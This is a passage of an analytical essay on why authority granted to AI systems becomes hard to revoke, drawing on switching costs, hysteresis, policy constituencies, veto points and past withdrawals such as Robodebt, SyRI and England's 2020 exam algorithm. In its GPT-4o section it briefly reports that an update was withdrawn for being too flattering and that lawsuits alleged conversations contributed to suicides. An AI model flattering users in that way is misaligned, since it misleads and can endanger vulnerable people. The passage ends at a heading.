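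When $x$ is between −4.5 and 9.1, each agency keeps using whichever it already uses, AI or officers. If $x$ is now 2 at two agencies, one could be right to keep using AI and the other right to keep using officers, only because $x$ was once 12 at the first.

The 50 that the first agency would have to pay to return discourages it from abandoning AI. The 100 it already paid to adopt the system does not affect that decision. If the officers retire and the cost of return rises to 150, the agency will tolerate a yearly loss of up to 13.6 before it leaves. Hysteresis can exist from the first day of a grant of authority, and it becomes path dependence in the narrow sense when using the system raises the cost of return.

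### What uncertainty adds

So far the agency has known $x$ for certain. *Entry And Exit Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1988) examines a firm that sells at a randomly changing price and can enter or leave its market at a cost. Without uncertainty, the firm's two thresholds depend only on the interest on those costs, just as 9.1 and 4.5 are a year's interest on 100 and 50, discounted because it is due at the end of the year. Dixit found that uncertainty widens the gap between the thresholds, which is significant even when the sunk costs are small.

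To see why, suppose the system now loses 8 a year. If that loss were certain to continue, keeping the system would be worth $11 \times (-8) = -88$, so the agency would pay 50 to leave. But next year a court will rule on how the agency must treat irregular earnings, and $x$ will then change permanently to either +12 or −28, with equal odds. The average of the two is still −8.

*If the agency leaves now*, it pays 50. Should the ruling be favourable, AI will be worth $11 \times 12 = 132$, and the agency can adopt it again for 100 and gain 32. That chance is worth $0.5 \times 32 / 1.1 = 14.5$ today, so leaving is worth

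$$-50 + 14.5 = -35.5.$$

*If the agency waits a year*, it loses 8 now. After a favourable ruling it keeps the system, which is worth 132. After an unfavourable one, keeping the system would be worth $11 \times (-28) = -308$, so the agency pays 50 to leave. Waiting is therefore worth

$$-8 + \frac{0.5 \times 132 + 0.5 \times (-50)}{1.1} = -8 + 37.3 = 29.3.$$

Waiting is better by about 65, so the agency keeps a system that it would have dropped under certainty.

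Whether it drops AI now or waits, the agency will end up with AI after a favourable ruling and with officers after an unfavourable one. The two choices differ only in what it pays for changing. If it waits, it has a half chance of paying the 50 a year later instead of certainly paying it now, which saves 27.3. It also avoids a half chance of paying 100 to return to AI, which saves another 45.5. These savings total 72.7, far more than the loss of 8 from waiting. The cost of adopting AI matters here because the agency might have to pay it again, not because it has already paid it once.

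The same reasoning delays adoption. If next year's ruling could permanently raise or lower $x$ by 20, an agency without AI should wait unless $x$ is already above 25.8, and an agency with AI should keep it unless $x$ is below −21.2. Under certainty these thresholds were 9.1 and −4.5. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit 1992) describes evidence of both kinds of delay in business. Firms hold off investing until prices are well above their long-run average cost, and they tolerate long periods of operating losses before leaving the market. Uncertainty thus favours whatever is already in place, which is the agency's officers until it grants any authority to AI.

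### When the news keeps not coming

A single court ruling delays the decision by a year, but repeated uncertainty can delay it for much longer, even if the agency reasons correctly every time.

Change the example so that each year brings only a 20 per cent chance of a ruling, again equally likely to be good or bad. In the other 80 per cent of cases, the agency loses another 8 and is back where it started. If $V$ is the value of waiting, then

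$$V = -8 + \frac{0.1 \times 132 + 0.1 \times (-50) + 0.8V}{1.1},$$

which gives $V = -2$. Leaving is worth about −39, including the chance to adopt AI again after a good ruling, so the agency waits. If no ruling comes, the calculation next year is identical and the agency waits again. After five years there is still about a one in three chance ($0.8^5$) that nothing has changed. By then the agency has lost 8 a year for five years without once making the wrong choice.

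Outsiders may find it hard to tell this agency from one whose director cannot admit a mistake. They can ask what event the agency is waiting for, when it is likely to happen, and what the agency will do if the news is bad. A director with good reasons to wait should be able to answer, and "the next version will be better" is a weak answer if the director also gave it last year.

Waiting is also right only if the agency has counted everyone's losses. In the single-ruling example, it should abandon the system immediately if its accounts omit more than about 65 in losses to claimants from the extra year of wrongful refusals.

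*Investment hysteresis under stochastic interest rates* lists continuing uncertainty and some freedom over timing among the conditions required for delay to have value. A deadline can remove that freedom. If a minister made the benefits agency make an irreversible choice today, it would compare −88 for keeping the system with −50 for leaving, and would leave. The president's order against Claude put federal agencies in a similar position, except that some officials moved slowly because they hoped the dispute would be settled.

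Cheaper reversals also shorten the delay. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* notes that Dixit's early work deals with investments that "immediately rust upon disuse", whereas Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*, also covers investments that an owner can partly reverse or mothball. The agency could suspend its AI system but maintain the data feeds, so that restarting would cost 10 instead of 100. That alone would not justify suspending the system at once in the single-ruling example, because waiting would still save 32 in switching costs against a loss of 8. If the agency also kept a trained reserve of officers, so that returning to people cost 5 instead of 50, waiting would save only 7.3, so the agency should suspend the system at once. Both kinds of standby cost money in ordinary years, which is presumably why few organisations would pay for them without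 a rule or a recent scare.

Uncertainty does not always delay exit. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, modelled a firm whose research might fail, and found that it could give up quickly as its prospects declined, sometimes while it still expected a profit. An AI pilot that has not yet decided any real claims may be more like this research than like a system in service, and so easier to drop.

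### Does the industry's spending entrench AI?

AI suppliers have made far larger commitments than any of their customers. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

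Investment on this scale might seem to make AI impossible to withdraw. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped for a similar effect around 1981. The executive expected that nobody in their right mind would stop the industry once it had "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

Long leases probably keep AI computing going for longer than it otherwise would. Suppose a company owes rent of 10 a year on a data centre. Filling it with new chips and running them would cost 20 a year and bring in 25. The company would not sign such a lease today, because the total cost of 30 exceeds the income of 25. But it already owes the rent, so it does better to buy the chips and lose 5 than to leave the building empty and lose 10. If the company can sublet the building or pay to end the lease early, the rent is no longer entirely sunk and the case for new chips weakens.

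The chips give AI much less protection. Large technology companies generally write off their servers over about five or six years, so the tenant of a 30-year lease will have to buy new ones several times. Each purchase is a new decision about money not yet spent. By Puffert's reasoning about durable equipment, chips that a company has already paid for give it a reason to keep using AI only until they wear out or become too expensive to run. The building and its power connection last longer, but they do not commit anyone to a particular use the way a railway's track commits it to a gauge.

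A reactor can do little except produce heat and electricity, whereas a data centre can be used to translate documents, generate video, run scientific simulations or store files without making decisions about anyone. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a 2024 McKinsey forecast that AI could account for around 70 per cent of data-centre capacity in 2030, out of a total of 171 to 219 gigawatts. The other 30 per cent would be 51 to 66 gigawatts, about as much as all the world's data centres needed in 2023. So if people stopped using AI altogether, ordinary computing could not fill the empty space for years.

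But an organisation can take back authority from AI and still use it for other work. Even if each benefit claim used 100 watt-hours of electricity, enough to run a laptop for about two hours, two million claims a year would draw only about 23 kilowatts on average. A single 100-megawatt data centre could serve more than 4,000 such agencies. If the director brought back the officers, the supplier would hardly notice the lost demand, and the officers might still use the same data centre to search case law or draft letters. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the world's AI computing goes into delegated decisions. If these decisions became a large share of paid use, suppliers would depend on them more.

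The agency doesn't owe the supplier's rent either. Industry spending adds to the agency's own switching cost only if the agency has signed a long contract that passes on some of the commitment, such as a minimum payment for ten years. Otherwise, the spending affects the agency mainly through the price. A supplier with idle chips will accept any price above its running costs. If those are 50p of the £2 it charges per claim, it could cut the charge to just over 50p to keep a customer. At two million claims a year, the agency would save about £3 million annually.

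That makes officers look more expensive, but £3 million is small next to a thousand salaries, so the price cut would rarely decide whether the agency goes back to using people. It could matter more for work the agency hasn't automated yet, because a cheap system attracts new uses. The $3 trillion also gives investors a reason to defend the use of AI politically, which could help keep authority with AI even where the buildings and chips themselves would not.

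## Constituencies and the rules a revocation must pass

Like investors, the benefits agency's supplier and the managers whose budgets depend on the system have a reason to defend the use of AI. Groups like these form a *constituency*, meaning that they gain from the system's continued use and can act to defend it. Most had no reason to organise before the agency adopted the system.

### How a programme creates its own defenders

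Policies can change politics by giving people new interests and new ways to pursue them, which political scientists call *policy feedback*. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) takes one example from the sociologist Theda Skocpol. After the American Civil War, Congress made pensions for Union veterans more generous, and the veterans then organised to demand further increases.

A programme can also give its defenders resources. Sweden let trade unions run unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union. Pierson notes that a policy's success may also come to depend on knowledge or skilled staff that an interest group controls, which gives the group influence over the policy. The benefits agency would have this problem if only its supplier knew how often the system made mistakes. The director would then need the supplier's evidence to decide whether to drop the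 supplier.

Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) examines how Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher tried to cut social programmes. American workers had paid into Social Security for decades and expected pensions in return, but their taxes were paying for people already retired. A switch to private pensions would have made one generation pay twice, once for the retired and once for itself. Britain's earnings-related state pension dated only from 1978, so few people drew much from it when Thatcher's government cut it heavily in 1986. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the comparison fits the idea that a young programme has fewer defenders.

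Nobody knows how common such feedback is. Pierson wrote in 1993 that the evidence for it was mostly illustrative and that researchers could not yet tell when to expect it.

### Who would defend the agency's system

At the benefits agency, at least five groups gain from the AI system. One is the integrator, the firm that connects the supplier's system to the agency's other software.

| Group | What it gains now | If another AI supplier takes over | If officers take over |
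|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | £4 million a year in charges | Loses the contract | Loses the contract |
| Integrator | Fees for connecting and maintaining software | May gain new work | Loses most of its work |
| Managers | Credit for low spending | Little change | Lose the savings |
| Housing department | An answer within a minute | Little change | Has to redesign its procedures |
| Claimants with simple claims | A quick decision | Little change | Wait longer |

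Only the supplier has much to lose from a replacement, and its rivals would lobby for one. All five groups have something to lose from reclamation, and no rival supplier would campaign for it. The officers' trade union might have done so, but the officers have moved to other jobs and left the union. Reclamation is likely to have fewer organised supporters the longer the system runs.

Together, the people whom the system wrongly refuses have more at stake than the supplier, but they may have less influence. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group can defeat a much larger one. Suppose that over five years the supplier makes a profit of £15 million and wrongful refusals cost claimants £30 million, or £500 each for 60,000 people. A £1 million campaign that makes the supplier ten percentage points more likely to keep the contract is worth £1.5 million to the supplier, so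 it pays for itself.

A claimant who spends a day campaigning might improve the chance of revocation by one in 100,000, which is worth half a penny to her. If all 60,000 claimants did the same, the chance would rise by 60 percentage points, which would be worth £18 million to them together. Each has a good reason to leave the work to the others, and many may not know that their claims were wrongly refused.

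Large groups do organise despite this, often through a body that offers its members some other benefit. Pierson cites the American Association of Retired Persons, which attracted members by selling health insurance and became a powerful lobby for older people. A charity that advises tenants could likewise collect cases of wrongful refusal during its ordinary work, and a single court ruling could then help everyone affected.

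### Why political advantages grow

In his later article on increasing returns, Pierson names four features of politics that tend to reinforce an early advantage, including the importance of collective action. People put effort into a campaign when they expect others to join, and much of the expense comes at the start, so an established group has a large advantage over a new one. Skocpol traced 58 American associations that had once enrolled a substantial share of the population, usually more than 1 per cent. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades. If AI suppliers form an association to defend one contract, it will probably still exist when the next contract is in danger.

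Politics also involves many institutions. Laws bind even the people who dislike them, and people develop skills and relationships that suit the laws in force. For example, landlords who have learned to submit records to the AI system would have to learn a different process if it were removed.

Third, people in power can change the rules to gain more power. Pierson regards this as a source of path dependence separate from those that Arthur and North described. At the benefits agency, the managers who run the AI system might also set the terms of its yearly review. If they measure only speed and cost per claim, the review will be favourable, which will raise their standing and make it easier for them to set the terms again.

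Politics is also opaque because it has no measure like price or profit to show whether something works, and years may pass between a decision and its effects. People then tend to accept news that fits what they already believe. A minister who thinks the system is fairer than the officers were may dismiss each wrongful refusal as an exception.

Pierson's reply to Liebowitz and Margolis includes three other features that make a mistake harder to correct: weak competition, poor learning and short time horizons. When an adviser raised the long-term finances of Social Security in 1981, Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, reportedly did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

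The remaining feature is a bias towards the status quo. Politicians know that their rivals may soon be in office, so they make their policies hard to undo, even if this restricts them too. They may also bind themselves so that others will trust a promise. A government that wants suppliers to invest in a system might guarantee its use for ten years, and a later government would inherit the guarantee.

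Governments can sometimes overcome these obstacles by ordering everyone to change at once. Pierson mentions Britain's move to metric units, but adds that switching costs were fairly low there and the main difficulty was getting people to switch at the same time. He doubts that governments will often force a change when switching costs are high.

### What happens when governments try to end things

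The political scientist Eugene Bardach wrote in 1976 that ending a public policy was "exceedingly difficult", and that governments rarely tried and rarely succeeded. Some policies end with a whimper as the money runs down. More of them end with a bang, when a long fight leads to a change of power and a single decisive order. Birchall, in *Termination Theory and National Climate Change Mitigation Programs*, summarises this work along with six obstacles that the policy scholar Peter deLeon listed in 1978:

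- People dislike admitting that the thinking behind a programme was wrong.
- Founders design organisations to last.
- An organisation can adopt new goals when the old ones lapse. The March of Dimes, an American charity, turned to other diseases after a vaccine for polio arrived.
- Coalitions form to defend the programme.
- The law may require a lengthy process.
- Stopping writes off past spending, and an alternative costs money to start.

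A coalition can resist termination for decades. The US government tried for nearly 50 years to close the National Hansen's Disease Center, a leprosy hospital, while patients, staff and the local community opposed it. *Afterward* (deLeon, 1997) found termination no easier two decades later, especially when unlikely allies joined forces out of self-interest. The benefits agency's supplier and a charity that relies on its quick answers could be such allies.

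Later research found that governments end things more often than Bardach's generation had thought. Herbert Kaufman had compared the US agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 had gone. That method misses every agency that came and went between the two dates, as Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out. Lewis followed 426 agencies created since 1946 and found that 251 of them, or about 59 per cent, had ended by the close of 1997. (The article itself gives 62 per cent.)

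But the work of these agencies usually continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for instance, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the commission's remaining functions. Whole programmes seem to end much less often than agencies do. An interview published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, cites research in which about 1 per cent of programmes ended outright each year and about 15 per cent ended within 20 years. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures use different definitions, but it suggests that governments change who does a job more readily than they stop doing it. Replacing one AI supplier with another is a change in who does the job.

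Programmes often end for reasons other than poor performance. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, lists three reasons for ending programmes (saving money, inefficiency and political ideology) and considers ideology the most important. In 2007, New Zealand's Labour government began a programme to make 34 public service departments carbon neutral. A National-led government took office after the November 2008 election and cancelled it, along with an older programme for local councils. Birchall interviewed senior managers and concluded that the new government mainly wanted to distance itself from Labour's climate agenda.

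Lewis also found that agencies were at greater risk when their opponents gained power. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* similarly finds that repeals of major US laws become more common when a party is united and has just regained power after a long time in the minority. A new minister who never liked the benefits system might therefore achieve more than an audit of it.

A shortage of money may protect the system. According to the model in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, if ending an agency is expensive, politicians are least likely to do it when budgets are tight. An agency that adopted AI to save money would find it especially hard to pay to train a thousand officers.

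Supporters outside government can also decide the outcome. Congress tried to eliminate four agencies in the 1980s and 1990s and succeeded with three. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* (2012) attributes the survival of the fourth, the National Endowment for the Arts, to the strong network around it. Four cases are too few to separate the network's effect from other differences between the agencies.

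One remedy is to give agencies internal incentives to evaluate their programmes and end those that do badly, as DeLeon (1977) suggests in *A theory of termination in the policy process*. The benefits agency's managers might be more willing to report wrongful refusals if the government let them keep part of the budget they would otherwise lose.

All these studies concern agencies, laws and programmes. An AI system that decides claims is a way of running a programme. Revoking its authority may be easier than ending the programme, because most claimants would still be paid.

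### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is probably the clearest example of a constituency forming around an AI system. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the menu of its chatbot, ChatGPT. Users protested online. Some had built creative work or daily routines around the older model, and others missed its warm manner or said they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have it back. The company restored it within days, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

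These users had advantages over the claimants whom the benefits agency had wrongly refused. They knew immediately what they had lost and could easily find one another online, and subscribers could cancel their payments. Giving in also cost OpenAI little, because it still had the model and could run it on the same computers.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead.

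The figure of 0.1 per cent understates the size of the constituency, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users was 2 per cent of those who had the choice. Even so, most people who could have kept using it had moved on. OpenAI also had reasons to retire the model. It had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too flattering, and lawsuits alleged that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides.

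The protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months. The delay may have helped OpenAI by giving users time to get used to the newer models. A similar overlap might reduce opposition at the benefits agency, if the officers were good enough to win over claimants who had liked the quick answers.

The case is weaker evidence about authority, because most of these users were attached to something they talked to and had not given it power over other people. They were also defending one AI model against another, and nobody proposed that humans take over the conversations.

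### Political spending by AI companies

Companies spend far more on politics than such users do. Leading the Future, a network of groups that raise money to influence American elections, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over separate state ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry is therefore not a single constituency, at least on regulation.

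Nearly all of this money concerns the general rules for AI companies rather than particular grants of authority. To defend its system's authority, the benefits agency's supplier would concentrate on the director, the minister and perhaps a few legislators, and it might talk about waiting times and never mention AI regulation. The military users who put off removing Claude helped to keep it in place without any lobbying. A company's political spending is therefore a poor guide to how hard its systems will be to remove.

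A general rule can take away somebody's power to revoke authority given to AI. In 2025 several large technology companies supported a proposal in Congress to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. It could have prevented a state from restricting automated decisions about its own residents. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal from a budget bill. Even well-funded lobbying can fail when an issue attracts enough attention, but a contract renewal at one agency would rarely attract that much.

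### Granting by 51 votes and revoking by 67

A constituency that cannot persuade a majority may still succeed if the rules let a minority block change. A *veto point* is a stage in a decision process where one person or body can block a change. Suppose a country has a single legislative chamber with 100 seats and a president whose veto takes 67 votes to override. The chamber votes 51 to 49 to let an AI system allocate disaster relief. The president, whose office will run the system, signs the bill.

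Five years later, members vote 60 to 40 to take this power back, but the president vetoes the bill. The attempt to override falls seven votes short, so the system continues although a majority opposes it. To override the veto, the opponents would have had to keep all 49 of the original votes against the system and win over 18 of the 51 members who had supported it. The president needs only 34 members to sustain the veto.

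Something close to this example happened in the United States in 2019. A 1976 law had allowed Congress to end a national emergency by a vote that the president could not veto, but the Supreme Court made such votes invalid in a 1983 ruling. When President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall, the Senate voted 59 to 41 to end it and the House of Representatives voted 245 to 182. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two thirds required. Before the 1983 ruling, Congress had granted the power on the understanding that a simple majority could take it back.

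A 67-vote threshold does not change over time, so by itself it does not produce path dependence. But it lets a fairly small constituency block revocation, and constituencies can grow. If only 20 members represent districts that gain from the system in its first year, they are too few to sustain a president's veto on their own. If that number later reaches 34, they may be able to sustain one.

Whoever controls the timetable has a further advantage. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, argues that people who benefit from existing arrangements can resist pressure for change by delaying until the public loses interest. Suppose a scandal over disaster relief raises the number of opponents to 70, which then falls by two a month as attention fades. If a committee chair holds the bill back for two months, only 66 opponents remain, one fewer than they need.

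Legislators can avoid the problem by writing an expiry date into the original law. If the grant lapses after five years, the president needs 51 votes to renew it, and the 60 opponents only have to vote no. But an expiry date doesn't bring back trained staff, and if nobody else can allocate the relief by then, some of the 60 may vote to renew a system they dislike.

Britain's benefits rules have fewer veto points because ministers can bring officers back without a new law. A British supplier would have to persuade the minister, because the support of 34 legislators would not be enough.

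### When other rules depend on the system

An authority can be even harder to remove once other laws rely on its judgments, as happened with credit ratings. Rating agencies are private companies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, that judge how likely a borrower is to repay. In the 1930s American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, began to use ratings to set how much capital brokers must hold, and many other rules followed. A bank that distrusted a rating could still have to act on it because the rules were based on ratings.

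Before the financial crisis of 2008, the rating agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Congress responded with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal regulators to find every rule that relied on ratings and replace the reference with another standard. They had a year for the review, but the removals took far longer. The SEC removed ratings from its main rule on money market funds in 2015, and from Regulation M, which restricts trading around new share and bond offerings, only in 2023.

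Another part of the Act halted public offerings of some asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by car loans, within days. It exposed rating agencies to lawsuits if a company quoted their ratings in certain offering documents, so the agencies refused permission to quote them. But an SEC rule required the sellers of these securities to disclose the ratings in those documents, so they could not lawfully include the ratings or leave them out. In July 2010 the SEC told Ford's finance company that it would not enforce the disclosure rule for the time being, and it later extended this relief indefinitely.

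Removing ratings from a rule didn't always remove their influence. Federal bank regulators now treat a bond as investment grade if the issuer has an adequate capacity to meet its commitments. A bank must judge this for itself but may consult ratings. A small bank with few analysts may have little else to rely on, which leaves the rating agencies with a good deal of real authority. The Act also did not bind state insurance regulators, who still use ratings widely.

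The benefits agency's system could become embedded in the same way. Suppose a housing law gives priority to tenants whose claims the system approves with a confidence score above 0.9, and a regulator lets lenders treat the same score as proof of a stable income. The director can switch the system off in a day but cannot amend either rule. A score from a new AI supplier could meet both requirements, but a written decision by an officer would not meet either of them. Law can also favour computers in general, as English courts do when they presume that a computer was working correctly.

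### When use creates opponents

Policies can create defenders, but they can also create opponents, which political scientists call *self-undermining feedback*. Pierson's 1993 article describes how American regulations of the early 1970s, many of which applied across industries, led executives who had previously had little in common to see that they shared an interest and to form or revive organisations to defend it. An AI system that wrongs a small group at one agency may never face such an alliance. If the same system also decided visas and school places, many more people would have a reason to join one.

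Data centres have already provoked organised opposition. On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

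Olson's reasoning helps explain why these campaigns did so well. The town next to a data centre bears much of the burden, while the people who benefit from its computing are spread across the world. But the votes were about buildings, and none took a decision away from an AI system. The benefits agency needs so little computing power that it could carry on even if most of the proposed data centres were never built.

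National polls show broader unease. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. That could make revocation popular under any government, but it also means that a change of government need not bring the system's opponents to power, whereas it often did for the agencies Lewis studied. People who want AI to develop more slowly may also still want benefit claims settled within a minute.

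A British experiment tested more directly whether people turn against AI in government when they think the government depends on it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,201 people each read three short descriptions of public services, one each on tax, welfare and bail. The researchers varied the descriptions at random. In some, officials did the work. In others, AI handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits but added a warning about either excessive dependence on AI and the loss of human capacity, the difficulty of challenging decisions, or the difficulty of understanding them.

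People who read only about AI's benefits trusted government more than those who read about officials (3.71 compared with 3.21), but they also felt less in control. On a scale from 1 to 7, their sense of losing control averaged about 4.5, compared with 4.14 among those who read about officials. Among people who read the warning about dependence, it averaged 5.43, and they trusted government less than those who read about officials.

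Of those who read about officials, 45.4 per cent wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23 per cent of those who read about the benefits. This may be because the AI described to the second group already gave them what they wanted. Among people who read any of the three warnings, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent wanted less AI.

The experiment is good evidence that such warnings change people's answers, at least for a few minutes. It is less clear that the change was due to dependence in particular, because the other two warnings had almost the same effect. Wuttke and colleagues also gave no comparable warning about human officials, who can also be slow, unfair or hard to challenge. And the participants answered questions about imaginary arrangements; they did not have to wait longer for a benefit or pay for a thousand officers.

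If the effect does carry over to real governments, it may come too late to help much. Voters are most likely to learn that an agency depends on AI when something goes wrong and the agency cannot cope without the system. By then the director would face more pressure to take the decisions back, but doing so would also cost more.

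## Systems that were withdrawn and systems that stayed

Governments have withdrawn many automated systems after something went wrong. These withdrawals offer a rough test of whether complements, switching costs and organised defenders make authority hard to take back. If they do, systems with more of them should take longer to remove.

### Counts of cancelled systems

In 2020, Redden, Brand and colleagues searched for automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled, and they published the results in *Automating Public Services* (2022). They asked researchers and campaign groups in several countries for examples, and found others in news stories and government documents. They listed 61 systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Just over half were in policing and law, and 12 were in welfare, mostly used to detect benefit fraud.

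Only 31 of the survey's 61 cases involved systems that had been in regular use. Governments dropped three systems during development and nine after a pilot. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mainly on facial recognition, that seem to have come before any use. Banning a system nobody uses does not take back any authority, so about half of the survey's cases are evidence about revocation.

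Redden and colleagues also recorded why each system ended. One system could have several reasons:

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Doubts within government about whether it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
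| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

DeLeon thought ideology mattered more than performance in ending government programmes, but doubts about performance come first among the reasons for withdrawing these systems. It may be easier to tell whether software works than whether a whole programme does, and easier for an official to call a system ineffective than unfair.

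Two later counts include companies as well as governments. In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that 24 of the algorithms had been dropped by at least one user. In *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems, 77 of which had been in service.

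The first figure is 60 per cent and the second is about 4 per cent, but neither measures how often attempts to have a system withdrawn succeed. Johnson and colleagues picked cases with plenty of public documents, which favours campaigns that attracted attention. Many entries in the database describe incidents after which nobody asked for the system to be withdrawn, and Chappidi and Singh looked only at entries whose recorded response included a word such as "suspension" or "termination".

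All three counts also overrepresent scandals, because a system that an office quietly switches off rarely makes the news. Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects, only one of which had reached deployment. The usual reasons were technical problems, money and organisational changes. In the incident database, by contrast, ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 cases and lack of resources in four.

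Individual cases are more useful than the counts for learning how long removal took once somebody had ordered it, because none of the counts records this. Four of the best known are Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch SyRI system, the algorithm used for England's 2020 exam grades and the British Post Office's Horizon. They are evidence about the organisations around a system, which is where the mechanisms operate. Because none of the four was a modern AI model, they are not evidence about how people treat software that can write, reason or hold a conversation.

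### Robodebt and SyRI

Robodebt, which ran from 2016 to 2019, was a system for finding Australians who had been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. The system would treat her as having earned the average, A$1,000, in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and would bill her for benefits she was entitled to. The auditors at the invented benefits agency found much the same fault.

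People who disputed a debt had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old. Redden and colleagues point out that the scheme continued for years after official reviews, news coverage and legal challenges had made the harm clear. The government had counted on more than A$1 billion in savings, which gave ministers and managers a reason to defend the scheme.

In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and officers then needed other evidence before they could bill anyone. Days later a federal court, with the government's consent, declared a debt raised from averages invalid. Repairing the damage has taken far longer than ending the practice. The government announced A$721 million in refunds in 2020, a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Even this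 slow repair is unusual, since Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations never revisit the decisions of an algorithm they have dropped.

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined records from several Dutch public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It had a legal basis from 2014, but municipalities used it in only a handful of projects. Campaigners sued in 2018, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy. The government stopped using the system and did not appeal. (The payments of €30,000 to wrongly accused Dutch families, often mentioned alongside SyRI, relate to a separate scandal over childcare benefits.) But in 2024 the Dutch senate passed a law that lets public bodies pool data against fraud and organised crime, which critics have nicknamed "Super SyRI".

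Both governments could stop Robodebt and SyRI quickly partly because the work these systems did was optional. If nobody flags suspects in a neighbourhood, benefits still arrive on time. Much of the work could lapse, though the governments would then miss some real fraud.

Arkansas did not have that option. The state used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, and those people still needed care after a court ruled against the algorithm. Johnson and colleagues write that officials "scrambled to develop a new process", which included training human assessors. Of these cases, Arkansas is the closest to a benefits agency that has to bring back its officers. It shows that a state can take authority back from an algorithm under a court order, though Johnson and colleagues don't report what this cost or how well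 the new assessors did.

### The 2020 exam grades

In 2020 the pandemic closed schools in England, and the government cancelled A-level exams, which largely decide university admission. Teachers sent in the grade they expected each student to get and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm to adjust the grades so that each school's results would resemble those of earlier years. A strong student at a school with a weak record could lose a grade or more because of how earlier students there had done.

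Students received their results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 39 per cent of teachers' grades, and students protested in the streets. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way, and each student got the higher of the teachers' grade and the algorithm's.

This was the fastest of the four reclamations, most likely because the alternative already existed. Teachers had submitted their grades in June, so the exam boards only had to issue those instead. Tran uses the term "retained option value" for a workable alternative that survives a commitment to a technology. Here the alternative survived by accident, because the algorithm needed the teachers' judgements as an input.

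Withdrawing the algorithm still caused problems. Universities had spent four days filling courses on the basis of its grades, and the government had to lift its cap on student numbers. About 38 per cent of A-level entries in England received one of the top two grades, up from about 25 per cent the year before. The algorithm was meant to prevent such a rise. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, it let teachers decide the grades without an algorithm, and exams returned in 2022.

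The students also had political advantages that people with a false welfare debt lacked. Hundreds of thousands of them learned their results on the same morning and could compare notes with classmates and teachers. Johnson and colleagues found more generally that algorithms in consumer products were withdrawn sooner than those used on people who might not know about them. OpenAI's customers had the same advantage, because they noticed at once when GPT-4o disappeared.

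### Horizon and the computer that courts presumed was right

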